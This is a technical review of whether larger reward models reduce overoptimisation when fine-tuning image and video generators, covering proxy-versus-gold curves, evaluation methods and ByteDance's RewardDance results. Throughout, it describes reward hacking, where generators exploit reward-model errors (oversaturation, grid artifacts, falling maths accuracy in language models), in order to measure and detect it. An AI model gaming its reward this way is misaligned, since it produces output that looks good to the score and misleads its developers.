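This limit applies however the developer fits the proxy, so it does not depend on the proxy's size. But the proof assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. A pretrained network does generalise from one answer to another, and a larger one may generalise better. A larger reward model could therefore still help, but the theory gives a reason to expect little benefit when there are few labels.

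Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, let the proxy choose among them, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward across training-set sizes, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 80.3% for √M. A statistical test could not distinguish the proposed form, √ln M, from ln M. With the two larger proxies, the tests on noiseless labels did favour √ln M.

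Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √ln M only from 2.5 to 3.6. The same pattern held, with a somewhat looser fit, when the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

These results concern choosing among existing answers. Aouad and colleagues trained no language model against the proxies and used no human preferences. Their work supports the same functional form at three proxy sizes, but they did not fit a law for proxy size, so it doesn't show how much adding parameters helps.

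### Do larger reward models make fewer errors?

Larger reward models often predict human choices better on ordinary test data. In the backbone comparison by Ma and colleagues, for instance, the 7-billion-parameter version of a VLM did clearly better than the 2-billion-parameter version.

In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) used a VLM to pick one of 16 images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium made for each of 398 prompts. The VLM chose by the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the image showed what the prompt described. People judged the chosen image correct for 71.1% of prompts when the VLM had 8 billion parameters and for 75.4% when it had 38 billion. This was a net gain of 17 prompts, 9 of which asked for specific numbers of two kinds of object. Bhatnagar warns that part of the gain may be due to chance.

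This step of the argument is the best supported, but higher accuracy alone does not make a reward model better for training a generator.

### Does accuracy carry over to unusual outputs?

The argument also requires that a model with fewer errors on ordinary images has fewer on the images that optimisation finds. Gao and colleagues similarly suspected that two proxy reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whether that loss came from their size or their data. They found weak evidence for this, using the gold reward of the best of 1,000 answers.

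*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports evidence against it, also from language models. Reward models that performed similarly on ordinary data gave very different rewards to a language model's answers after it had been trained against one of them. That training could fail to improve the score from another reward model trained on the same data. So accuracy on ordinary data did not determine how these models scored unusual answers.

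Both findings can be true, because larger proxies may be more robust on average even if individual models with equal accuracy differ widely. The tests also put different amounts of pressure on the proxy. The best of 1,000 answers is still one that the original language model wrote, while reinforcement learning can make such answers common and also produce others that the original model would almost never write. A developer who switches to a larger reward model can therefore expect an improvement on ordinary outputs, but the new model may still have the fault that the generator exploited.

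### Do large and small models share their errors?

A larger reward model can remove errors caused by a smaller model's limited capacity, but not errors in the labels. If annotators prefer strong colours at first glance but would tire of them later, a larger network will learn the first-glance preference more accurately. Gao and colleagues could not observe this problem because their gold model's labels were correct by definition, which they call the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another, so a gold reward model may not reveal some of the proxy's errors. Their gold model and proxies all used the architecture of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

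Larger models may also acquire the same errors during pretraining. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. This agreement was stronger between more accurate models, even those from different companies. Part of it may arise because the questions that accurate models still miss may include some with a wrong answer key or one very tempting option. The study also tested question answering, whereas a reward model scores preferences. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that better models have fewer errors in common.

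Bhatnagar's experiment gives similar evidence for images. Three VLM judges evaluated two groups of images that people had labelled as wrong. A VLM had picked the images in the first group from sets of 16. Those in the second group came from a generator trained by reinforcement learning on the GenEval detector. The table shows how many of these wrong images each judge accepted in two checks.

| Judge | Picked by a VLM, first check | Detector-trained, first check | Picked by a VLM, second check | Detector-trained, second check |
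|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 34.7% | 18.8% | 40.9% | 6.7% |
| Idefics3, 8 billion | 32.2% | 17.7% | 35.7% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 33.1% | 14.6% | 35.7% | 7.9% |

All three judges were much more lenient towards images that another VLM had picked, and the judge with four times as many parameters hardly differed from the smaller ones. Bhatnagar concludes that the picked images tend to contain errors that VLMs overlook. The judges may also have been lenient because the images from the untrained generator more often had objects in the wrong position, which VLMs may judge poorly even without selection. In either case, the larger VLM shared much of the weakness.

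Experiments that combine several reward models raise the same concern. In *Helping or Herding?*, some forms of reward hacking survived because all the combined models made similar errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the combined judgement of several evaluators. With long training, the combined reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. Disagreement between models does not reliably reveal such errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a finding by Gleave and Irving that the estimated uncertainty of a group of reward models was only weakly related to their error, partly because all the models came from the same language model.

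These results make it unsafe to assume that a small reward model shares no errors with a larger one trained on the same labels, but they do not measure how many errors the two share.

### Why the curves may not transfer to images

Even the two methods that Gao and colleagues tested followed different formulas. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so they advise against comparing methods by divergence. They note that a very small, well-aimed change could greatly alter a model's behaviour at a low divergence. ReFL aims its changes by passing the reward model's gradient directly to the generator, and the language-model experiments don't show which formula it would follow.

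Following a gradient can also cause problems unrelated to the reward model's errors. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, studied guidance, which uses a reward to steer an image during sampling without changing the generator's weights. In a simple case with an exactly known reward, the generator draws numbers from a bell curve with variance 1, and the reward is −(x − a)², which is highest at a target a. At a guidance strength of 1, the ideal balance between reward and closeness to the original distribution moves the mean two thirds of the way to the target and reduces the variance to 0.33. Practical guidance often relies on a single guess at the finished sample. By the paper's formulas, this moves the mean about 8% past the target and reduces the variance to 0.14.

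The generator overshoots and loses variety even though the reward contains no error, so a larger reward model could not correct this. The result suggests, but does not show, that the same happens in ReFL, which also scores a single prediction of the finished image but differs in that it changes the generator's weights.

The horizontal axis, KL divergence, is also harder to measure for diffusion models. A language model gives the probability of each token, so researchers can use samples to estimate the divergence. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that for diffusion models, the divergence between the distributions of finished images has no simple formula. Researchers instead add up the divergences of the denoising steps, which gives only an upper bound. This sum depends on the sampler as well as on the images. Flow-GRPO's formula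 for a step divides by σₜ², so halving the noise setting σₜ quadruples the contribution of the same distance between the two mean predictions. As the noise approaches zero, the sum can grow without limit even if the two generators make almost identical images.

Nobody appears to have published a curve of gold reward against KL divergence, with fitted coefficients, for an image or video generator. Bhatnagar's best-of-n results come closest. They count an image as correct only if two automatic judges both accept it. A single image from the untrained generator was correct for 41.2% of prompts. When the 8-billion-parameter VLM chose among 16 images, its pick was correct for 58.8% of prompts, and with 32 images this rose to 60.3%. By the best-of-n formula, d is at most 1.4 for 16 images and 1.6 for 32. The curve flattens over this range but does not turn down. Gao and colleagues went as far as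 d ≈ 3.2, so the range tested for images may be too short to show a peak.

Other work has measured this trade-off at separate points. *PRDP* (2024) describes training Stable Diffusion with KL penalties of different strengths, using an aesthetics predictor that ignores the prompt as the reward. With a weak penalty, the images matched their prompts less well, as measured by HPSv2 and PickScore. The aesthetic score still rose considerably under a strong penalty, without worsening the match. These results show that the trade-off exists in images, but penalty strength does not measure how far a generator has moved from its original state, and the same strength can give very different results in different generators.

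*DiT-Reward* (2026) compares two reward models, HPSv3 and a new one built on an image generator's network, during training with Flow-GRPO. Reward hacking emerged at a similar stage with both, and the paper marks step 1,020 as a common threshold. By that step, one generator may have moved further from the original model or gained more true quality than the other, so the timing alone does not establish that the reward models were equally robust.

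## Which measurements tell a real gain from exploitation?

A developer who sees the proxy reward rise needs another measurement to find out whether the images have improved. Each of the usual measurements covers only part of true quality, and a generator that exploits its reward model can still score well on most of them. This is most likely when the measurement closely resembles the reward.

### Human comparison

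People's judgements are the closest available measure of true quality. Raters usually see two outputs for the same prompt, one from each generator, and say whether the first is better, about the same or worse. The Good-Same-Bad (GSB) score summarises their answers. In the version that Wu and colleagues used for video in RewardDance, it is

GSB = (G − B) / (G + S + B)

where G, S and B are the numbers of "good", "same" and "bad" judgements. The score runs from −1, when the first generator loses every comparison, to 1, when it wins every one. With 150 good, 100 same and 50 bad judgements, it is 100/300, or 0.33.

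To find the uncertainty, treat each judgement as a value of 1, 0 or −1. For N independent judgements, the standard error is

√[((G + B)/N − GSB²) / N]

In the example this gives √[(0.667 − 0.111)/300] ≈ 0.043, so the 95% interval is about ±0.08. The difference between two scores is less certain. If a second generator scores 0.25 against the same opponent with the same number of judgements, it trails by 0.08, with a 95% interval of about ±0.12. Several raters' judgements of the same pair of outputs are not independent, so adding prompts usually helps more than adding raters.

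Some published leads are small by this standard. In the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), over 100 professional evaluators compared image generators on 1,000 prompts. HunyuanImage 3.0 led its predecessor by 14.10%, which is well beyond chance, but led Seedream 4.0 by 1.17%. If each prompt counts as one judgement, the smaller lead would be distinguishable from zero only if the evaluators had judged more than 96% of the pairs to be ties.

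Papers that report GSB do not all use the same formula. *Reg-DPO* (2025), a paper on video generation, uses (G + S)/(S + B), which gives 1.67 for the example above. The two formulas can also rank results differently. Counts of 100 good, 200 same and no bad give 0.33 again under the first formula, but only 1.5 under the second. Papers can avoid the problem by publishing the three counts.

Human comparison can also miss exploitation. A rater who sees one pair at a time cannot notice that a generator draws nearly the same picture from every noise pattern. A generator could also win on first impressions, for example by using strong colours. For *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers compared 3,200 pairs of images in about four hours, or one pair every 4.5 seconds, to train a generator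 directly, without a reward model. At that pace, 300 judgements at each of ten checkpoints (saved versions of the generator) would take less than a day, but they would record only first impressions.

Raters agree more when the question is more specific. Bhatnagar asked whether an image matched its prompt, and two raters agreed on 98 of 100 images, whereas the annotators behind ImageReward agreed on about 65% of preferences. However, the narrower question misses other aspects of quality, since an image can match its prompt and still be ugly. Even with consistent answers, a small test can miss a real difference. Bhatnagar compared images picked from an untrained generator's attempts with images from a generator trained by reinforcement learning. On 80 prompts, the picked images scored 1.3 points lower with human raters (interval −8.8 to +6.3). On all 398 prompts, they scored 5.5 points lower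 (interval −10.3 to −0.8).

Readers can judge human evaluation results only if the paper describes how they were collected. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) surveyed text-to-image papers and found problems with the reliability and transparency of their human evaluations.

### Reward models not used in training

A check that takes fewer resources is to train on one reward model and measure with another. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced the gradient method DRaFT, trained generators on HPSv2 and used PickScore as an approximate measure of over-optimisation. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) plotted the score from a held-out reward model against the training reward. If the held-out score rises slowly or falls as the training reward increases, the generator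 is probably over-optimising.

A fall in the held-out model's score is usually more informative than a rise. It shows that the generator is gaining something that the training reward model rewards and the held-out model does not, although this may be a difference in taste rather than exploitation. A rise can come from better images or from an error that both models make.

Two reward models can share errors because their training labels share a bias. If annotators for both models preferred bright pictures, both models will have learned that preference. Their training sets may also overlap. HPSv3's training data includes samples from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, and from the ImageReward dataset, so HPSv3 is not a fully independent check on a generator trained with PickScore or ImageReward. Models can also share a backbone. PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned from CLIP, and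 if CLIP's image features barely differ between a normal hand and a malformed one, neither model can penalise the malformed hand reliably. Finally, the datasets may lack the same kinds of image. If none contains severely oversaturated pictures, every model has to extrapolate from mildly saturated ones, which people often liked.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with UnifiedReward-Think, a VLM that compares pairs of images, and reported the best results on four image-quality scores. One of the four, UnifiedReward, is from the same model family as the training reward. The other three (ImageReward, PickScore and an aesthetics predictor) are more convincing evidence of a real gain, though they are not independent of one another.

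The same paper found that training on HPSv2 made images oversaturated, while training on UnifiedReward gave them a dark style. When two reward models err in opposite directions like this, each may be a useful check on the other. A generator could still score well on both by exploiting an error they share, such as failing to penalise a sixth finger.

### Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a test set of image pairs that people have compared. The test images come from generators that existed when researchers collected the data. Late in the generator's training, however, the reward model must score images from a generator that has been trained to produce high-scoring images.

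Test accuracy weights a reward model's errors by how common the affected images were before the generator was trained against it. Suppose two reward models behave identically except that one overrates extreme saturation, and 10 of 1,000 test pairs contain an extremely saturated image. If the faulty model gets all 10 wrong and the other gets them all right, their accuracies differ by only one percentage point. After long training against the faulty model, most of the generator's images may be extremely saturated, and the faulty model would then rank many pairs drawn from those images wrongly.

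*Helping or Herding?* treats this as underspecification, meaning that the training data don't determine how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), also on language models, found that accuracy alone may not predict how much training raises the reward. One predictor, which averaged accuracy with the spread of the rewards, worked better when accuracy was measured only on answers from the language model being trained.

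For an image generator, the equivalent is to collect new human comparisons between images from late checkpoints and measure the reward model's accuracy on them. This would show whether the reward model still ranks images correctly after training has changed what the generator produces. Each reward model would need its own set of late images, because each leads its generator to produce different ones.

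### General VLM judges

A general VLM can rate images without training on preference data, so it has not learned the biases of a particular annotation project. *ImagenWorld* (2026) compared a VLM's ratings with those of people and found the closest agreement on relevance to the prompt. On artifacts, however, the VLM agreed with people less well than people agreed with each other. It penalised unreadable text, glitches at boundaries and misaligned layouts too little. A generator whose training had produced such defects could therefore keep a good VLM score.

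How much this matters depends on which images the VLM judges. Bhatnagar compared images that a VLM had picked from an untrained generator's output with images from a generator trained on the GenEval detector. People and two automatic judges assessed the same 796 images. One automatic judge was another VLM, and the other used an object detector and a CLIP colour check, as GenEval does.

| Judged by | Picked images correct | Trained generator's images correct | Difference in points |
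|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |
| VLM judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |

The trained generator's lead roughly doubled under the detector judge and disappeared under the VLM judge. Each judge favoured images that a system of its own kind had helped produce.

The error rates explain the result. If people find a share q of the images correct, and a judge accepts a share a of the correct images and f of the wrong ones, it will report

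a·q + f·(1 − q)

The VLM judge accepted 95.0% of the correct images in both groups, but it accepted 34.7% of the wrong picks and only 18.8% of the trained generator's wrong images. Its overall acceptance rate was therefore about the same for the picks (0.950 × 0.704 + 0.347 × 0.296 ≈ 0.77) and the trained generator (0.950 × 0.759 + 0.188 × 0.241 ≈ 0.77), which hid the real gap between 70.4% and 75.9% correct. The detector judge erred mainly on correct images, accepting 89.7% of the trained generator's but only 78.9% of the correct picks.

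A judge can be fairly accurate overall and still mislead in a comparison, because its errors cancel out only if they are equally common for both generators. Before the main experiment, a hand check of 50 images that both judges had accepted found all 50 correct. But checking accepted images cannot show whether a judge wrongly rejects one generator's images more often than the other's. For that, people also have to label rejected images from each generator separately.

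Adding a second judge may not solve the problem. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) compared VLMs' picks of images for 300 prompts about particular cultures with human ratings. A 4-billion-parameter VLM barely beat random choice. The picks it kept when the candidates were reordered were much better, but keeping picks that a weaker second judge agreed with tended to preserve wrong ones. For an 8-billion-parameter VLM, which had almost no position bias, discarding the picks that changed after reordering mostly removed good ones.

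Judges that compare two images should at least see them in both orders. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) did this with GPT-5.4 and recorded "same" whenever the two orders gave different winners. This removes errors caused by image order, but not the VLM's preferences about the images themselves. The paper used 150 prompts. If its proportions of good, same and bad matched those in the earlier example, the interval around its GSB score would be about ±0.12.

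### GenEval and other rule-based benchmarks

GenEval's explicit rules make its judgments easy to explain. *GenEval* (2023) reports that the benchmark agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, close to the 88% agreement between two annotators. Generators have changed since then while the rules have stayed the same, so the 83% figure may not hold for newer generators.

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human annotations of images from eight generators and compared them with GenEval's scores. The table shows some of the results with the original prompts.

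| Generator | GenEval score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

For the oldest generator, the two scores are close. GenEval scores Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 17.7 points too low and wrongly ranks it below Bagel. One cause is that GenEval's detector was trained on photographs in which, for example, dining tables usually appear from above and surrounded by chairs, so it may miss a correct table in a different setting. GenEval's position rule also rejects some correct images, such as one of a suitcase under a table, because the objects overlap too much.

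Because of these errors, a generator can raise its GenEval score without becoming more accurate, by learning to draw the same objects in ways that the detector recognises more easily. Bhatnagar's results are consistent with this. On prompts with objects that the detector knows, the official GenEval code and the reward version used in training accepted 81–86% of the trained generator's correct images, but only 56–70% of the correct picks from the untrained one. Their scores put the trained generator 10 to 17 points ahead, while people's judgements put it 6 or 7 points ahead. Reinforcement learning had improved the generator, but by less than the GenEval scores indicated.

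A generator can also score well on GenEval while losing quality that the benchmark does not measure, as happened in the Flow-GRPO run without a KL penalty. Bhatnagar found that a generator trained without the penalty was also less accurate on new prompts.

Auditing the images that GenEval rejects is a partial remedy. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 such images and judged 190 correct. This is consistent with the drift that Kamath and colleagues measured, but GPT-5.5 may be too lenient, and auditing only rejected images can only raise the score because it misses any that GenEval wrongly passed.

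GenEval 2 replaces the detector with a VLM that answers a separate question about each element of the prompt. Kamath and colleagues found that this method ranks a randomly chosen correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for a single question about the whole prompt. They argue that it will also drift more slowly. The method still checks only whether the image matches the prompt, so a generator could pass with oversaturated colours or a repeated composition.

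### Artifact tests

Artifact tests check for defects that other scores tend to miss. General preference scores can't replace these tests. For example, HPS performed little better than chance in Hong and colleagues' test with 202 pairs of clean and flawed images.

An artifact test covers only the faults its designers thought of. A test for malformed objects will not detect oversaturation, and a generator could pass it by drawing one simple, well-formed object in every picture. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses a 38-billion-parameter VLM to detect visual styles that the user didn't request. The VLM answers four yes/no questions about each image, without reference to the prompt. Similar questions could track the pale backgrounds or dark tones that different rewards have produced.

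The timing of the test also matters. When McAllister and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO for a long time without a KL penalty, grid patterns appeared in the images, faded and returned. They were severe at epoch 830. A test on one checkpoint could easily have missed them. The researchers infer that the reward penalised the grids, but only weakly.

### Diversity and distance from the original generator

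Diversity measures compare the images that a generator makes for the same prompt. Bhatnagar found that 32 images from the trained generator were equivalent to 3.1 clearly different ones, compared with 4.3 for the original. The trained generator's correct images were also more alike than the original's, so fewer mistakes cannot fully explain the drop in diversity. Perceptual diversity, the visual distance between images, can reveal a collapse that no single-image score detects.

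A generator can hack its reward without losing diversity, and random distortions might even raise the diversity score because they make images differ. Low diversity may also be harmless when a prompt allows only a few good outputs.

The KL divergence from the original generator measures how much the generator has changed, but not whether it has improved, because a small change can exploit a reward-model error close to the original outputs and a large one can correct a common fault. KL is more useful as the horizontal axis of a plot, where readers can compare two generators after a similar amount of change.

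### DiT-Reward, a full training run under outside judges

*DiT-Reward*, published in June 2026, tracked the proxy reward and the scores from two outside judges over the same training runs. Its reward model reuses the network of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The network takes an almost clean image and the prompt, and a small added head turns its internal features into a score. The team trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same mixture of preference data as HPSv3, so the two kinds of backbone can be compared on the same labels.

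Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was then fine-tuned with Flow-GRPO, once with each reward model. Both runs used groups of 16 images and the same KL penalty. Every 60 steps, the generator made images for 2,048 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rated each image from 1 to 10 on agreement with the prompt, visual quality, realism and richness of detail, and also gave an overall score.

In the run with DiT-Reward, the proxy reward rose steadily from −0.94 to 5.06. Taken literally as a Bradley-Terry score, that 6-point gain predicts that people would prefer the later image in more than 99% of pairs. But the judges' scores peaked while the proxy was still rising. The table shows the original generator's overall score and the average over 18 checkpoints from step 60 to step 1,080.

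| Judge | Original generator | Trained with HPSv3 | Trained with DiT-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 7.18 | 7.41 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.53 | 6.61 | 7.02 |

Both judges preferred the DiT-Reward run at all 18 checkpoints, but they disagreed about whether HPSv3 had helped. Averaged over the run, GPT-5 rated the HPSv3 images slightly below those of the original generator, and Gemini-3-Flash rated them slightly above. If the team had used only one judge, its conclusion about HPSv3 would have depended on which one it chose.

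The separate ratings show a trade-off within the overall score. With GPT-5 as the judge, DiT-Reward led on average by 0.39 points for visual quality, 0.38 for realism and 0.49 for detail, and its leads were larger with Gemini-3-Flash. It trailed by about 0.1 on prompt agreement under both judges because it fell behind late in training.

Visible reward hacking appeared near step 1,020 in both the HPSv3 and DiT-Reward runs. In both, faces and objects became stiff and front-facing, invented details accumulated, and the images followed their prompts less closely. Images from the HPSv3 run also became more saturated and higher in contrast, sometimes with implausible shapes, while those from the DiT-Reward run tended towards muted colours and unrequested faces. The two reward models had learned from the same human choices, so sharing training data does not make all their errors the same. A held-out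 reward model trained on this data would be most likely to miss the faults that appeared in both runs.

One limit of this design is that the step-1,020 mark comes from looking at images rather than from a measured threshold. Each reward model had only one run, and neighbouring checkpoints of a run resemble each other, so winning at all 18 is strong evidence about these two runs but much weaker evidence that a repeat would turn out the same way. Both judges are VLMs, which may be too lenient towards artifacts.

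The paper also reports a second reward model, built from the smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to test how backbone size affects accuracy. The table gives the share of human choices each model predicted correctly on four test sets.

| Backbone | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion, fully trained | 57.9% | 60.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| 8.1 billion, only the head trained | 57.5% | 60.9% | 78.0% | 72.3% |
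| 8.1 billion, fully trained | 67.0% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 77.6% |

The larger backbone was 5.8 to 9.1 points more accurate when the team trained the whole network. When frozen, it did no better overall than the smaller one, so its advantage depended on fine-tuning. The comparison covers only two sizes, and the two pretrained generators may differ in other ways. It measures accuracy on fixed pairs, and the paper describes no generator trained against the smaller reward model, so it does not show whether the larger one is harder to exploit.

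### Comparing reward models fairly

Two training runs can look different only because one has progressed further. McAllister and colleagues developed an algorithm that raised the reward much faster than Flow-GRPO. Compared epoch by epoch, it would also seem to reduce diversity faster, but at equal reward the two algorithms had lost about the same amount. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) also matched methods by reward, training each one until its aesthetics score approached 6.0 and then comparing the other scores. It repeated the comparison at several reward levels and found that its own method held up well at scores below 7 but declined slightly above that, which a comparison at 6.0 alone would not have shown.

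Runs that use the same reward model can be matched on proxy reward. When a study compares different reward models, their scores have no common scale, so the runs have to be matched on KL divergence or training progress instead.

KL divergence is in principle a better basis for comparing runs than the number of training steps, provided that researchers calculate it with the same sampler, noise setting and number of sampling steps for every run. Training steps are easier to match but less exact. With GRPO, matching them is a reasonable approximation because normalisation removes differences in reward scale. ReFL combines the reward with the original pretraining loss, so a reward model with a wider range of scores can have more influence per step.

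One checkpoint per run is not enough, even with good matching. Gold-reward curves rise and then fall, so a single comparison might measure one generator before its peak and the other after it. The scores also contain sampling noise. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* estimates that scoring one image per prompt gives a standard error on its benchmark of 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2-klein. Scoring four images per prompt roughly halves both errors. With one image per prompt, two Stable Diffusion checkpoints would have to differ by about 3.6 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

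At a minimum, researchers comparing reward models would start every run from the same generator and use the same prompts, training algorithm and KL penalty. They would save several checkpoints before and after the expected peak in image quality, and have an independent judge score images from each one. The judge could be people, or a model that differs from the reward models in both backbone and training data. If it is a model, people would also check a sample of accepted and rejected images from each run. The researchers would then compare the runs at equal KL divergence or equal progress, by final score, and by best checkpoint. They should choose each run's best checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. To attribute a difference to reward-model size, they would also need reward models from one family,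 trained on the same data with the same loss, and more than one run per size.

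## What did the experiment with reward models of 1 to 26 billion parameters find?

In RewardDance, which ByteDance's research group Seed published in September 2025, Wu and colleagues trained reward models of five sizes, fine-tuned the same image and video generators against each one, and had people rate the results. Ratings improved at almost every increase in size. However, the paper gives only one result per size, and the reward models differed in more than parameter count.

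ByteDance was already moving towards larger reward models before RewardDance. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) describes an image generator fine-tuned against three CLIP-based reward models, one each for prompt agreement, aesthetics and text rendering. For the next version, the company switched to VLMs. The *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) says that, among reward models of 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters, the larger ones performed better, but it lacks the figures that RewardDance provides.

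### A score relative to a reference image

For images x₁ and x₂, a prompt y and a task instruction i, the reward in RewardDance is the "yes" probability:

r = P("yes" | x₁, x₂, y, i)

In the published example, the instruction tells the VLM to act as a professional evaluator of image quality and check how well the objects, any written text, the style and the surroundings match the prompt. The VLM must then say whether image 2 is better than image 1. In one training example, the prompt is for a dog with white ears. The dog's ears are black in image 1 and white in image 2, so the correct answer is "yes", followed by an explanation of the difference.

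A stronger VLM wrote these explanations, which the paper calls chain-of-thought data. Wu and colleagues trained the reward model on two formats, one with the answer first and one with the explanation first. They used the answer-first format to fine-tune the generator because it is faster. The reward model therefore gives its score before any reasoning, so the explanations can affect the score only through what the model learned from them in training.

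The other image in the comparison is a reference chosen by best-of-N sampling. Before reinforcement learning starts, the generator makes N images for a prompt, the reward model compares them in pairs, and the images with the most wins become references. N was at most 16, and comparing every pair of 16 images takes 120 comparisons. If the reward model ranks images consistently, a new image from the generator as it was before reinforcement learning has only a 1 in 17 chance of beating the best of 16.

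The reward model therefore selects the references that it later compares new images against. A larger model could help by selecting better references and by scoring new images more accurately, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Errors can also affect both steps. If a reward model overrates strong colours, its references will tend to be strongly coloured, and the generator will need even stronger colours to beat them.

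Wu and colleagues then used ReFL, which trains the generator on the gradient of the "yes" probability. The quality of the reference affects this gradient. If p is the probability of "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no", then p = σ(z), where z is the difference between the VLM's internal scores for the two answers. The rate at which p changes with z is

dp/dz = p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a generator that easily beats a weak reference gets very little signal for improving further.

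The paper does not offer this explanation, but its comparison of references fits it. Avoiding poor references seems to have mattered more than finding excellent ones. Seedream 3.0 reached a human-rated score of 83.6 out of 100 with the best two of 16 images as references, 83.1 with the best two of six, 82.7 with two unselected images, and 80.6 with the worst two of 16.

### Results for images

The score comes from Bench-240, a set of 240 prompts that ByteDance built for Seedream 2.0. Human evaluators check whether each image shows the key elements of its prompt, and the maximum score is 100. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, an openly available generator, and the version of their own Seedream 3.0 that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

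The researchers also tested each reward model by using it to guide a search during sampling, without changing Seedream's weights. The sampling program starts from several noise patterns, repeatedly adds noise to partly finished images and denoises them again, and keeps the candidates that the reward model rates highest. The search used the faster variant of the reward model, which scores one image without a reference.

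| Reward model | FLUX.1-dev, fine-tuned | Seedream 3.0, fine-tuned | Seedream 3.0, search only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 70.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| 2 billion | 72.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| 4 billion | 72.2 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| 8 billion | 73.0 | 81.6 | 79.3 |
| 26 billion | 73.6 | 84.8 | 80.5 |

The largest reward model gave the best result in every column, but its lead over the smallest was much larger on Seedream than on FLUX.1-dev. The smallest model produced a gain of 3.7 points on FLUX.1-dev, compared with 6.6 for the largest, and only 0.8 points on Seedream, compared with 10.7.

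The steps between the smaller models are also uneven. Going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.7 points on FLUX.1-dev and 0.4 on Seedream, while going from 2 to 4 billion lowered FLUX.1-dev by 0.2 and raised Seedream by 4.2. If size alone were responsible, the pattern of gains should have been more similar across the two generators.

Chance could explain some of these differences. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but if each prompt counted as a single right-or-wrong judgement, the 95% interval for the difference between two runs would be roughly ±7 to ±8 points. The true interval is probably narrower, because every run used the same prompts and an image can get partial credit. Even by this rough estimate, the 9.9-point gap between the smallest and largest reward models on Seedream is too wide to be explained by the choice of prompts, though the 2.9-point gap on FLUX.1-dev could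 be.

The last two columns hint that fine-tuning exploited the small reward models' errors more than search did, a possibility the paper does not discuss. With the two smallest reward models, search did better than fine-tuning by 0.2 and 1.0 points. From 4 billion parameters upwards, fine-tuning did better by 1.1, 2.3 and then 4.3 points. Fine-tuning optimises harder than search, which could lead it to exploit errors more. But search's leads are small, and the two methods used different variants of the reward model. Small reward models may also provide poor gradients, which would affect only fine-tuning because search does not need gradients.

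### Results for video

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned ByteDance's video generator Seedance 1.0 on two tasks, making a clip from text alone and animating a given first frame. Raters compared the clips with those from the same generator before reinforcement learning. The table shows Good-Same-Bad scores in percent, so +28% means that wins exceeded losses by 28 percentage points.

| Reward model | Text-to-video | Image-to-video |
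|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +28% | +29% |
| 2 billion | +32% | +34% |
| 4 billion | +41% | +37% |
| 8 billion | +45% | +41% |
| 26 billion | +49% | +47% |

The test set, SeedVideoBench-1.0, has 300 prompts for each task. The uncertainty in the 4-point text-to-video gap, between +45% and +49%, depends on how often raters judged two clips to be the same, which the paper does not report. Assuming one judgement per prompt, the 95% interval would be about ±8 points if the fine-tuned generators never lost a comparison, and about ±14 if raters never chose "same". Using the same prompts for both runs might narrow the interval, but probably not enough to distinguish the two scores. With separate sets of judgements, that would take roughly 1,200 to 3,700 prompts.

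The same applies to nearly all neighbouring pairs in the table. Only the 9-point step from 2 to 4 billion parameters in text-to-video might exceed its interval, and only if losses were rare. According to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0* (2026), the newer version of the benchmark selects its samples to reduce variance when there are few evaluations.

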